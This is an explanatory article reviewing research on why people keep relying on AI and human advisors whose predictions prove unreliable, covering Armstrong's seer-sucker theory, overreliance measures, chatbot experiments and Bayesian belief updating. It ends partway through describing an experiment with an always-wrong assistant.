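# Why People Keep Relying on AI Advisors Whose Predictions Prove Unreliable

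## The demand for forecasts that do not work, and what overreliance means

An AI advisor is any AI system whose prediction, answer or recommendation a person may accept or reject. Examples include a tool that gives a judge a risk score before a bail hearing and a chatbot that answers a question about a rash. People often act on mistaken output from such systems, sometimes after seeing the same system fail. Psychologists, computer scientists and management researchers who study this behaviour call it overreliance. People paid human experts for poor forecasts long before they could ask a machine, and one of the main explanations for the habit dates from that time.

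### Armstrong's seer-sucker theory

J. Scott Armstrong, a forecasting researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, named the habit in a magazine article, *The Seer-Sucker Theory*. Armstrong (1980) wrote that no matter how much evidence there is that nobody can see the future, "suckers will pay for the existence of seers." The theory concerns forecasts of change, and Armstrong allowed that experts are useful for other things, such as assessing current conditions.

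The article makes two claims, and the evidence for them differs. The milder claim is that expertise beyond a low level, which a person can reach quickly, does not make forecasts more accurate. In a study by Austin Grigg, psychologists with doctorates, trainees and undergraduates listened to ten-minute interviews with three clients and predicted how each client would fill out personality tests. The psychologists did no better than the trainees, though both groups beat the undergraduates. In another study, twelve health professionals predicted how long 379 mental patients would stay in hospital. Their accuracy ranged from 63% to 86%, and those with more experience in psychology did no better. Forecasts like these have some value, but a client could have bought the same accuracy for less, and Armstrong advised hiring the cheapest expert.

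The stronger claim, that people pay for forecasts with no value at all, rests mostly on evidence from the stock market. In *Can Stock Market Forecasters Forecast?* (1933), Alfred Cowles examined 255 editorials by William Peter Hamilton, a Wall Street Journal editor known for predicting the market correctly. According to Armstrong's account, Cowles found that Hamilton had forecast 90 changes in the market between 1902 and 1929, 45 of them correctly. Cowles also looked at 20 insurance companies, 16 financial services and 24 financial publications around 1930, and each group did slightly worse than the market average.

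The Hamilton count is less secure than it looks. Brown, Goetzmann and Kumar (1998), in *The Dow Theory*, reexamined the same editorials and found that Hamilton's calls earned positive risk-adjusted returns. A forecaster can do poorly on a tally of hits and misses and still earn such returns, because the tally gives a small wrong call the same weight as a large right one. Comparing raw returns is also flawed, because it ignores how much risk the investor took. Dimand and Veloce (2010), in *Alfred Cowles and Robert Rhea on the Predictability of Stock Prices*, point out that Rhea made a similar objection in 1933.

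Cowles's later work supports Armstrong better. *Stock Market Forecasting* (1944) compared 11 forecasters with a random forecasting record and found that they beat it by an average of 0.2% a year. The best beat it by about 6% a year and the worst trailed it by almost as much. A group with no skill might show a similar spread, since the luckiest of 11 guessers will usually look good. But Dimand and Veloce note that Cowles accepted in 1944 that one forecaster, whom he did not name, had succeeded for too long for chance to explain it.

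Armstrong also listed some exceptions. Sportswriters forecast football scores a little better than students and faculty did, and bookmakers did slightly better than the sportswriters. He found no study in which expertise brought an important advantage, but he wrote that the conditions under which the theory holds "are not well known" and that it might not apply to every area of forecasting. Results about stock pickers and clinicians therefore do not automatically carry over to weather forecasters or software.

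The more lasting part of the article is the section headed "Is Accuracy Irrelevant?", where Armstrong asked why a rational client would keep buying forecasts if they were useless. He answered that the client may want to avoid responsibility, because someone who has hired the best expert available escapes blame when the forecast fails. His main example was the New York courts that went on accepting psychiatrists' predictions of which patients were dangerous.

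Another of his examples does not fit the blame explanation well. Experts forecast how many beds six Michigan hospitals would need, and the administrators were satisfied only when the forecasts matched what they already believed. Otherwise they ignored the experts, and their own decisions led to a 50% oversupply of beds. Since they overrode the advice, they were not using it to avoid blame, and they seem instead to have wanted endorsement for a plan they already had.

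### Reliance, overreliance and calibration

Reliance means acting on an advisor's output. It is a behaviour, whereas trust is an attitude, and one can exist without the other. For example, a clerk may distrust a scoring system but still have to follow it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on people who make decisions with AI advice and warns that ratings of trust do not show whether people follow the right advice.

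Overreliance is following advice when it is wrong, or when one's own judgment would have done better. Underreliance is rejecting advice when it is right, or better than one's own judgment. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) gives the example of a doctor who rejects an AI's accurate diagnosis. The pairing goes back to 1997, when Parasuraman and Riley described the misuse and disuse of automation as opposite failures.

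*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), which traces that history, treats overreliance as typically unintentional, a result of misplaced trust or expectations. That is too narrow for Armstrong's question, because it leaves out the manager who knowingly follows a weak forecast to avoid blame. Excluding such managers by definition would prejudge the question before looking at the evidence.

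Researchers differ on how to count overreliance. Suppose a person thinks the answer is A, the AI also says A, and the person stays with A, but the right answer is B. Under what Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, this is overreliance because the final answer agrees with wrong advice. Under the newer "appropriateness view," it is not, because the advice changed nothing. Ten of their 22 experiments used the first view and ten used the second, so two published rates of overreliance may measure different things. In 20 of the 22, people gave an answer before seeing the AI's advice and could then revise it, which lets researchers see whether the answer changed. The participants in 20 of the 22 experiments were laypeople or crowd workers, so the results may not apply to doctors and judges.

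Calibration is how closely an advisor's stated confidence matches its accuracy. If an advisor gives 100 answers with 70% confidence and about 70 are right, it is well calibrated at that level. If only 50 are right, it is overconfident. A well-calibrated advisor can still be useless. For example, one that gives heads a 50% chance before every toss of a fair coin is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help anyone choose which side to bet on.

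### When following a fallible advisor is reasonable

Imagine a user who answers yes-or-no questions and is right 50% of the time. An advisor is right 60% of the time, and the user has no way of telling its good advice from its bad. Over 100 questions the user alone can expect 50 right answers, and by always following the advisor, 60. Following half of the advice, picked blindly, gives 55. If the user blindly follows a share *r* of the advice, expected accuracy is

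0.6*r* + 0.5(1 − *r*) = 0.5 + 0.1*r*

and this keeps rising until *r* reaches 1. The user should follow the advisor every time, though it fails four times in ten.

This user followed advice that turned out to be wrong on 40 questions. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) separates two ways of grading such reliance. Outcome-graded reliance is good when a person accepts advice that turns out right and rejects advice that turns out wrong, so all 40 cases count as overreliance. Strategy-graded reliance is good when a person follows advice whenever doing so is expected to give the better result, and by this standard the user made no mistakes.

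The best policy changes once the user can tell which advice is worse than their own judgment. Suppose 20 of the 100 questions concern the user's home town, and the advisor gets 6 of those right where the user would get 10. The advisor gets 54 of the other 80 right. Following it on every question still yields 60 correct answers, while overriding its advice on the local questions yields 64.

Overriding an AI does harm when its advice is correct. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) describes an AI that is right 66.7% of the time and people who follow 66.7% of its recommendations. Their decisions are 100% correct if they override only its mistakes, but 33.3% correct if they override only its correct recommendations. So we learn rather little from how often people follow an AI unless we also know which advice they follow. For this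 reason, *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) separates the loss from relying too much or too little from the loss from failing to distinguish when to follow the AI and when not to.

Some tasks make it easy to tell good advice from bad. Fok and Weld describe an AI that claims a maze has a way out and highlights the path. Checking the path takes much less work than finding one, so a person can catch the AI's mistakes even if the AI is worse at solving mazes on average. Fok and Weld argue that most tasks offer no such check. Forecasts are especially hard to check because the event that would confirm or refute them has not happened yet. Much of the experimental evidence on AI advice comes from factual or reasoning questions, where users can sometimes look up the answer, so it may overstate how well people can tell good predictions from bad.

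A system is reliable or unreliable on a particular task, and users need to know how it compares with whoever would otherwise decide, so the claim that "AI is unreliable" is too general to use. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* that tested its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, on 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. An earlier preprint, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), describes the test. The diagnostician starts with minimal information and decides which questions to ask, which tests to order and when to commit to a diagnosis, while a program called the Gatekeeper supplies the findings. MAI-DxO reached the expected diagnosis in 83% of the cases, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Physicians reached it in 36% with textbooks and online references, and in 22% without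 them. On more typical emergency cases, the AI scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

On cases like these, a physician who dismissed the AI on principle would make more errors than one who followed it. If physicians with those average scores overrode it blindly in one hard case out of five, expected accuracy would drop from 83% to about 74%. The AI still got around 52 of the 304 cases wrong, and a physician who always followed it would have made the same errors. Always following it would still be the better policy unless the physician had some way to spot those 52 cases.

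The study was limited to generalist physicians working individually, and EconoTimes notes that the simulation included no specialist teams and did not establish patient outcomes. The study also compared the AI with physicians without testing whether they would take its advice. It therefore suggests what could be lost when doctors reject good advice, but it does not measure how often they do so.

*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams answering questions with AI help, provides some evidence on that second point. The teams missed 3.9% of their opportunities to be helped by correct AI advice. When they had started with a correct answer, the AI misled them 1.7% of the time. These rates have different bases, so they don't show which failure happened more often overall, but underreliance was more likely when there was an opportunity for it. When one AI agreed with a team's wrong answer,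 the share of missed help rose to 64.5%.

### What advice is worth apart from accuracy

So far the only reason to follow an advisor has been that it is more often right. Armstrong's question calls for a longer list of reasons, and a simple device can keep them apart:

*value of advice = gain in accuracy over one's own judgment + relief from blame + relief from anxiety + legitimacy − cost*

Legitimacy means that the people who judge a decision accept it as proper, whatever its result. Cost includes the time and effort of getting the advice as well as the fee. Relief from blame, relief from anxiety and legitimacy are non-accuracy benefits, which a user gains even if the advice is wrong. The sum is only a way to keep track of these terms. They have no natural common unit, and they overlap, since a decision that others accept as proper will usually attract less blame.

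The device does show how demand can survive when the first term, the gain in accuracy, is zero or negative. A fund manager might pay $10,000 a year for market forecasts that are right exactly as often as the manager's own guesses. After a bad year, the manager can tell clients that a respected service made the same call. If that protection is worth $15,000 to the manager, the subscription leaves the manager $5,000 better off. If the forecasts are worse than the manager's guesses, following them costs the fund money, but the clients bear most of that loss. The manager still gets the full protection and may have no reason to cancel.

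A simpler explanation is that buyers do not know how inaccurate the forecasts are. Armstrong also raises this alternative to the blame explanation, noting that few people look at the evidence about experts, and describes how poorly people search for evidence that they are wrong. In an experiment by P. C. Wason, subjects saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and tried to discover the rule behind them by proposing other sequences. The rule was any three increasing numbers. Only about 25% found it, because most people settled on a guess such as "add two each time" and proposed only sequences that fitted it. Similarly, a client who remembers the forecasts that came true and forgets the rest will overrate a forecaster and pay in good faith for accuracy that does not exist.

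Both explanations could be true of the same person, but they predict different behavior. A mistaken buyer should stop, or at least offer less, after seeing an honest record of the advisor's past predictions, while someone who pays to avoid blame should continue as long as the people who assign blame remain impressed. Researchers cannot distinguish these buyers by sales figures, which is the weak point in Armstrong's argument about investors. He took their continued spending, despite overwhelming evidence that the forecasts did not work, as a possible sign that they wanted to avoid responsibility, but many of them may never have seen that evidence. Experimenters can separate the two explanations better, for instance by selling people predictions of coin flips, because they then control what the buyers know and can be certain that the advice is worthless.

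## How often people follow wrong AI advice

Experimenters can measure how often people follow wrong AI advice by deciding in advance which of the advisor's answers will be wrong. Published rates range from under 2% to about 80%. Much of that variation comes from differences in what researchers count.

### Three measures

Suppose a user answers 20 multiple-choice questions, sees an AI's answer to each, and can then change their own. The AI is wrong on 8 questions. The user initially answered 5 of those correctly and 3 incorrectly. After seeing the AI's answers, the user switches to its wrong answer on 3 of the 5 they had right, and ends up with its wrong answer on all 3 they had wrong.

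The user's final answer agrees with wrong advice on 6 of 8 questions, so the share of wrong advice followed is 75%. The AI contradicted 5 correct answers and the user gave up 3 of them, so the share of initially correct answers abandoned is 60%. Some researchers instead divide by all initially correct answers, including those the AI agreed with. If the user began with 12 correct answers out of 20, the same behavior gives a rate of 3 in 12, or 25%.

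The first measure corresponds to the traditional view of overreliance, so it needs a comparison group without the AI to show how many of the mistakes people would have made anyway. But it works even when people consult the AI before forming a view.

For numerical estimates, researchers use the weight of advice:

*weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)*

Weight of advice measures how far people move from their own estimate toward the advice they receive. It is 0 if they ignore the advice and 1 if they adopt it outright. If a person guesses that a town has 10,000 inhabitants, an AI estimates 16,000, and the person settles on 13,000, they have moved 3,000 of the 6,000 between the two estimates, so the weight is 0.5. If the town really has 15,000 inhabitants, the advice cut the person's error from 5,000 to 2,000. If it has 11,000, the advice doubled the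 error from 1,000 to 2,000. The weight is 0.5 in both cases, so a high weight is a sign of overreliance only where the advice was worse than the person's own guess.

### Puzzles with a chatbot that is wrong half the time

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people seven reasoning puzzles, each with an intuitive but wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone, and 238 could consult a chatbot on each puzzle. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the correct answer or the intuitive wrong one, at random, with a short explanation.

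People opened the chatbot on a little over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. People who worked alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Those with access to the chatbot got 71.0% right when it was set to be correct and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong.

The 79.8% figure overstates the harm because the chatbot's wrong answer was also the intuitive one, and people working alone were wrong 54.2% of the time. If those who opened the chatbot were about as able as everyone else, the advice caused roughly 26 of the 80 percentage points, and they would have made the other errors without it. The effect may be even smaller, because people who enjoy effortful thinking, and who may be less prone to such errors, opened the chatbot less often.

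Access to the chatbot also helped slightly on balance. Averaged across the two kinds of puzzle, people got about 51% correct with the chatbot and 46% without it. The chatbot was right half the time, while people working alone were right 45.8% of the time, so someone who couldn't tell its good answers from its bad ones had reason to follow it. By Fok and Weld's strategy-graded standard, following it was not obviously a mistake. The rise in confidence is harder to defend. People with the chatbot rated their confidence at 77.0%, against 65.3% for those without it, which is a bigger gain than the gain in accuracy. Their confidence did not fall significantly as they met more faulty answers.

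In a third experiment, with 450 people, Shaw and Nave tested whether incentives and feedback would help people reject faulty advice. About half of the participants earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and found out immediately whether each answer was right. They rejected faulty advice 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for the other participants, but still followed it more than half the time. They also followed correct advice slightly more often, 92.2% compared with 87.6%, so they were better at telling correct advice from faulty advice.

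The improvement looks weaker next to what the same people could do alone, which the experimenters checked with one puzzle per person:

| Condition | Alone | With faulty advice | With correct advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No payment or feedback | 42.4% | 30.7% | 68.5% |
| Payment and feedback | 64.2% | 45.5% | 81.0% |

Payment and feedback made people much better at the puzzles. But faulty advice lowered scores by about 12 points in the unpaid group and about 19 in the paid group, relative to working alone. A baseline of one puzzle each is noisy, so the difference between 12 and 19 may not mean much, but there is no sign that payment and feedback made the drop smaller. Across both kinds of advice, the paid group scored 63.3% with the chatbot, about the same as without it. Shaw and Nave gave payment and feedback together, so the separate effect of each is unknown.

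### Giving up "I don't know"

A person who doubts both their own answer and the AI's can decline to answer. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, measured how often people do this in five experiments with 3,132 participants. They asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could always leave a question blank or write that they didn't know. The researchers picked details that rarely appear in online text so that the language model, Step 3.5 Flash, would invent an answer, and it was wrong almost every time.

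In the second experiment, people declined to answer 44% of the time without AI and 3% of the time when they could request AI advice. This was the largest drop in the five experiments; in the first, the rate fell from 36% to 6%. In the unpaid conditions where the researchers scored accuracy, the share of questions people got right fell from 27.5% without AI to 9.2% with it. In the one experiment that asked about confidence, the average rating rose from 29.6 to 75.9 on a 100-point scale.

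The fall in accuracy is the more informative result because it shows that some people gave up answers they knew or could have guessed. If people had used the AI only for questions they would have left blank, they would have given more wrong answers but just as many right ones. Instead, they gave about a third as many right ones.

In the unpaid conditions, though, a wrong answer cost no more than a blank, and passing on whatever the AI said was free. The last three experiments dealt with this by paying some participants 10 cents for a right answer and deducting 10 cents for a wrong one, with nothing gained or lost for declining. The results were as follows, with the experiments numbered as Marcoccia and colleagues number them:

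| Experiment | Paid for accuracy | Declined, no AI | Declined, AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Study 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Study 3 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Study 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Study 4 | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Study 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Payment helped people who had the AI, mainly because they used it less. In Study 3, where a reminder of the payment rule appeared beside every question, they asked for advice on an average of 4.53 of the six questions, compared with 5.27 without payment. They were still far less accurate than people without AI. The average paid participant would lose about 36 cents over the six questions with AI and about 3 cents without it, while someone who declined every question would lose nothing.

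In Study 4, the advice appeared on the screen without anyone asking for it, as AI summaries now do in search engines. The results on these film questions hardly changed, perhaps because most people asked for the advice when they had the choice. Shaw, however, has argued that showing people an AI's answer differs from letting them choose whether to consult a live system (Dolan, 2026, *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to "cognitive surrender," study finds*).

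Whether it is sensible to delegate to an AI depends on what the user could have known, and these users received no feedback. Marcoccia and colleagues therefore go too far when they rule out sensible delegation to a reliable tool because the AI was nearly always wrong. When they tried the questions on GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed the hardest one but were often right on the others. Someone who used a good chatbot every day would have had fair grounds to expect a correct answer here. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has tested whether an AI that is usually right reduces "I don't know" answers to the same degree.

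Even so, this deference is unusually high compared with what older research on advice found. Marcoccia and colleagues note that people typically move only about a third of the way toward a human advisor's advice, even when moving halfway would make them more accurate.

### Advice that people had grounds to doubt

Two experiments published in 2024, before the current generation of chatbots, gave participants more information to weigh against the advice. For *Trust and Reliance on AI*, Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck ran a paid experiment in which people could compare the advice with information about their situation. Merely knowing that the advice came from an AI led people to follow it even when it contradicted that information and their own assessment. Their choices often hurt other people as well as themselves. This is closer to overreliance in the full sense than the film questions are,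 because participants had evidence against the advice and followed it anyway.

Holbrook and colleagues simulated drone strikes in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). Participants saw a quick series of images marked as enemies or civilians, then had to say which a given target was and decide whether to fire a missile. A robot randomly agreed or disagreed with their choice, and they could then change it. When the robot disagreed, people changed their choice about two thirds of the time, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%.

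Shaw and Nave's chatbot was slightly more accurate than the people who consulted it, whereas the robot's advice was random. People who were right 70% of the time gave up their own judgment to follow it. But they did not know that its comments were random, and the images went by so fast that many must have been unsure what they had seen. The task also tested recognition, so it provides little direct evidence about forecasts.

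The researchers tried to make the decision feel serious by showing participants pictures of civilians, including children, and of the devastation after a strike. But no lives were at stake, and the other experiments put only cents at risk. Raees and Papangelis describe research in which people overrely less when a mistake would have worse consequences, as with an unprofessional email to a boss compared with a judgment about the tone of a tweet. Laboratory rates may therefore be too high for decisions that people take seriously. For casual questions to a chatbot, where people earn nothing for a right answer, the unpaid conditions may be the better guide.

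Most of these experimenters also planted the errors, so they controlled how often the advisor was wrong. The rates they report apply only to cases where the advice is wrong. How often people are misled in ordinary use also depends on how often the AI errs. If people follow 80% of wrong answers and the AI is wrong 5% of the time, they follow wrong advice in 4% of consultations. If the AI is wrong half the time, that rises to 40%.

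### Preferring a human and following the AI

Researchers at City St George's, University of London, compared people's stated preferences with their actual investment decisions. *Ненавидите нейросети?* ("Do You Hate Neural Networks?"; Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report, describes experiments with 1,250 people, who preferred human advisors but were influenced just as much by AI advice. Ракурс's news item *Неприязнь к искусственному интеллекту не уменьшает его влияния на людей, установили ученые* explains that finding the advice useful outweighed disliking its source. Surveys that ask people whether they trust AI would suggest much less reliance than these experiments found.

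In a poster, Musso and Kappes (2023) presented two earlier experiments that used this method, with 138 and 578 people, and that seem to belong to the same project. Participants said which kind of advisor they preferred, then played an investment game for real money with advice from either an AI or a human. The game lasted 32 rounds in one experiment and 26 in the other. The researchers measured how much people used the advice. In *AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making*, Musso asks whether a preference for human advisors affects the use of advice at all.

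Like the weight of advice, these results measure influence and don't show overreliance by themselves. An investor who dislikes AI but gives good AI advice the weight it deserves is behaving well. The results do show, however, that stated dislike of AI offers little protection if the advice is bad.

In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) asked people to choose between two virtual index funds, one of which was strictly better. Participants could in principle have identified the better fund by comparing the two, without predicting the market. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of people choosing it by over 20 percentage points, while a chatbot that promoted the worse fund lowered that share by almost 30 points. The chatbot had just as much influence when the researchers presented it as provided by a bank and disclosed the bank's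 interest. Human advisors who stood to gain from their advice also swayed people, but significantly less.

### Algorithm aversion

Some well-known evidence points the other way. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) let people watch a statistical model make forecasts, such as how well business students would do, given their application data. Participants then chose whether to bet on the model's forecasts or a human's. Those who had watched the model were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it beat the human. The paper gave the name "algorithm aversion" to this tendency to abandon an algorithm after seeing it err, even when it is more accurate than a person. Because the experiments used forecasts, the result is more relevant to Armstrong's question than most of the chatbot experiments are.

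Later work narrowed the claim. In 2018 the same three researchers found that people would use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. *Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that laypeople gave more weight to advice when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than from other people. The two sets of results are compatible because participants in the 2019 study had not seen the algorithm fail. *AI Appreciation and Financial Advice* (Merkle, 2025) tested for aversion to AI in three paid experiments, in which 1,176 people received investment recommendations from ChatGPT or a financial professional. The results favored appreciation over aversion.

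If aversion is a reaction to visible errors, it should hardly appear in experiments that hide the errors, as most of the chatbot experiments did. The exception is Shaw and Nave's third experiment, where people learned after every puzzle whether they had been right. They rejected more faulty advice but also followed more correct advice, whereas people who had turned against the chatbot would have followed less of both. However, those rates cover only the puzzles on which people opened the chatbot, and someone who had lost faith in it could have stopped opening it.

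The kind of task may explain part of the difference. A wary person can check an AI's answer to a puzzle and accept it if it is correct, but someone who has seen a model's forecasts turn out wrong can usually only decide whether to keep using the model.

### Experts who rarely gave way

*AI, Take the Wheel* reports the lowest rate of overreliance, 1.7%, and its teams missed 3.9% of their chances to benefit from good advice. The study had 23 experienced trivia players compete in nine teams, with help from 16 AI systems that other people had built. When a team received advice on a question, it first agreed on its own answer, then saw answers from two AIs, each with a confidence score and an explanation, and chose a final answer.

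The 1.7% is not comparable with Shaw and Nave's 79.8% because it is the share of correct first answers that teams abandoned, which leaves out every question on which they had no good answer to begin with. Teams had no answer, or little confidence in the one they had, in 50.7% of cases. In those cases they adopted an AI's answer 96.3% of the time, and the AI was right in 73.4% of them. On those figures, teams adopted a wrong AI answer in roughly one in eight decisions. The experts therefore followed a good deal of wrong advice by the measure used in the puzzle experiments, though they usually had no better answer of their own.

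The finding that teams were more often too stubborn than too trusting also rests on few cases. Teams started with a correct answer in 42.8% of 1,440 decisions, and the 1.7% of those answers they abandoned amount to only about ten. The finding depended on the AIs' answers as well, since the share of correct answers abandoned rose above 10% when both AIs gave the same wrong answer.

Still, the arithmetic probably doesn't fully explain the low rate. The players knew the subject, committed to an answer before seeing any advice, and could talk it over. They also had two advisors, so when the advisors disagreed, the players knew at least one was wrong. The researchers didn't plant any mistakes in the AIs' advice, although they did choose questions that exploited known weaknesses of AI. With the AIs' help, the teams got 81.7% of the answers right, more than either the players or the AIs got alone.

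The tournament also gives some evidence on what people do after seeing an advisor fail. In another part of the game, the AIs could answer on their own, wrong answers counted against the team, and players could mute an AI they no longer trusted. One AI answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence after the opening words of a question described a large-headed man in a multicolored top hat. The correct answer was Christ, and the team immediately asked to mute the AI. Recent accuracy was the best predictor of muting, and eight of the nine teams scored more points by muting than they would have by leaving their AIs on.

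Teams often muted an AI too late or too early. In 73% of cases, they muted it too late, after it had already lost them points. When they muted it too early, they did so by almost ten questions on average and missed the good answers it would have given. The same players thus showed both overreliance and something like algorithm aversion. They got better at taking advice over the rounds. When the two AIs disagreed and one was right, teams picked the right one 27.1% of the time in the early rounds and 75.0% by the end.

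Each session lasted about two hours, which is long for this field. Raees and Papangelis found that researchers mostly measure reliance in one-off interactions and have rarely studied how it changes as people gain experience with a system. A single session cannot show whether people consult an advisor again days after catching it in a mistake, or keep buying forecasts for years, as Armstrong's investors did.

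## Why users fail to notice that an advisor is unreliable

A user can learn from experience that an advisor is unreliable only if four things happen. The advisor must make a claim specific enough to turn out wrong. The user must then see the outcome, remember what the advisor said, and attribute the error to the advisor. Learning can fail at any of these steps, and it is more likely to fail with forecasts than with answers to factual questions.

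### Where learning breaks down

A forecast that a share index will end December below 5,000 can turn out to be wrong, but a forecast that "markets may see some turbulence this year" can hardly fail, because most years bring some turbulence. Probabilities are also harder to check than they look. If an AI gives a 70% chance of rain and the day stays dry, the forecast may still have been good. To find out, the user would have to collect dozens of 70% forecasts and count how many of the days were wet.

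Users can't judge an advisor by even a definite claim until they know the outcome. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) points out that advice about money, diet or careers may take a long time to prove right or wrong, and that many historical, interpersonal and political questions never get a decisive answer. By the time an AI's five-year forecast comes due, the developer will probably have replaced the model that made it, so the user learns about the old model rather than its replacement.

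Some outcomes stay hidden because the user followed the advice. Suppose a bank rejects 100 loan applicants whom an AI has scored as likely to default. If 80 of them would have repaid, the bank never finds out, because it never lent them the money. The bank discovers the AI's mistakes only when applicants it approved default.

Advice can also change the event it predicts. If an AI warns that a pump is about to fail and an engineer replaces it, the engineer cannot tell whether the warning prevented a breakdown or was a false alarm. Conversely, a widely believed forecast that a bank will collapse may start the run that brings it down, making the forecast look accurate even if it had no basis.

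People can miss an advisor's errors because they forget what it predicted. In an essay in Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* (2011), the journalist Dan Gardner and the psychologist Philip Tetlock describe the annual issue in which *The Economist* forecasts the coming year. People around the world read it and then forget it. The issue for 2011 had no hint of the Arab uprisings, the Japanese tsunami or the killing of Osama bin Laden, but a reader would have had to keep the magazine to notice the omissions.

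Finally, a user who remembers the advice and sees the outcome may still not connect them. Someone who rewrites a job application on a chatbot's advice and gets no interview might blame the chatbot, the job market or a stronger rival. Jones and colleagues note that real outcomes like this have many causes, so users can seldom clearly trace a failure to the assistant.

Weather forecasting avoids most of these problems. Gardner and Tetlock rank weather forecasters among the best-calibrated professionals researchers have studied, and attribute this to their habit of making explicit predictions and revising them in response to clear, timely feedback. People who use the forecasts get much of the same feedback, since they can see within a day whether it rained.

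### How much one checked answer is worth

A user might think there is a 90% chance that an advisor is right 90% of the time, and a 10% chance that it is right only half the time. The user can calculate how far to change their mind with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence.

The odds that the advisor is poor start at 1 to 9. A poor advisor gives a wrong answer 50% of the time and a good one 10% of the time, so each wrong answer multiplies those odds by 5. Each right answer multiplies them by 50/90, or 5/9. After ten checked answers with five errors, the odds are

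(1/9) × 5⁵ × (5/9)⁵ ≈ 18.4

which is a probability of about 95% that the advisor is poor. Ten checks are enough to overturn a strong belief. One check isn't. If the user checks a single answer and it is wrong, the probability rises only to about 36%, so the user should still think the advisor is probably good. If that answer is right, the probability falls to about 6%. And if the advisor really is no better than a coin, half of the users who check it once will see a right answer and come away more confident in it.

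Forgetting errors can mislead a user more than checking too few answers. Suppose the user checks all ten answers but later remembers the five right ones and only one of the five errors. The same calculation then gives a probability of about 3% that the advisor is poor, which is lower than the user's initial estimate. Excusing four of the errors as bad luck has the same effect as forgetting them.

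Users revise their beliefs about an AI's reliability less than Bayes' rule implies. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, reanalyzed an experiment in which 240 people each worked through 30 tasks in grammar, travel planning and answering questions about images. After every task, participants learned whether the AI had been right and reported how likely they thought it was to be right in future. In 67.3% of the 7,200 cases, they did not change their estimate. On average, estimates moved about half as far as Bayes' rule implied.

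Some of this inertia is harmless. In the worked example, the user at first expects the advisor to be right 86% of the time (90% of 0.9 plus 50% of 0.1). One right answer raises that to just under 88%, a change so small that someone using a 0-to-100 scale might not bother to report it. One wrong answer lowers it to about 76%, so ignoring an error is a much bigger mistake than ignoring a success. Biswas and colleagues found that people were more likely to change their report when the result was further from what they had expected. They also warn that people may change their minds slightly without changing the number they report.

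*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) suggests that people can learn how accurate another agent is from feedback. Its participants judged the accuracy of a human or AI agent over 16 sets of problems, and made most of their adjustment within the first four to six. However, feedback did little to correct their view of themselves. People paired with a low-accuracy agent still expected to score about as well as the agent, although the average participant scored about 3 points higher. Someone who knows that an advisor is poor but thinks they are no better has little reason to stop following it.

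### Judging an advisor by one's own opinions

Users who never learn the right answer can still compare the advice with what they already believe. Pescetelli and Yeung (2018), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, proposed that people trust advisors who agree with them, and give the most weight to agreement on questions they feel sure about. In their first experiment, 46 volunteers glimpsed two boxes of dots, said which held more and how confident they were, and then heard a virtual advisor's opinion. Only half of the volunteers got feedback on their answers, but both groups came to value the more accurate advisors.

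This works because two people who are usually right will usually agree. If a user is right with probability *a* and an advisor with probability *b*, and they make their errors independently on a two-option question, they agree with probability

*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)

On two-choice questions, a user who is right 70% of the time will agree 62% of the time with an advisor who is right 80% of the time, and 50% of the time with one who guesses. That difference is hard to see over 20 questions. On questions where the user is 95% likely to be right, the agreement rates are 77% and 50%, a difference that is easier to notice. Users who never learn the correct answers can therefore judge an advisor by how often it agrees with them when they are confident, provided their confidence tracks their accuracy.

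Users who judge an advisor by how often it agrees with them will overrate one that makes the same mistakes they do. If a user is right 70% of the time, an advisor that repeats the user's answers is also right 70% of the time, but it always agrees with the user and so looks better than an independent advisor that is right 80% of the time. When Pescetelli and Yeung made advisors' errors overlap with participants' own, participants who received no feedback misjudged the advisors in this way. Shaw and Nave's chatbot would also seem reliable to many users by this measure, because its wrong answers were the intuitive ones that many people reach unaided.

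### Four experiments with an assistant that was always wrong

Jones and colleagues tested whether people can recognize a bad AI advisor in conversation. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts. One asked whether the water level in a swimming pool goes up or down when someone moves a rock from a floating canoe into the water (it goes down). People got about half right, no better than guessing. They then discussed five of the questions with an AI assistant, usually for a minute or so, and answered again.

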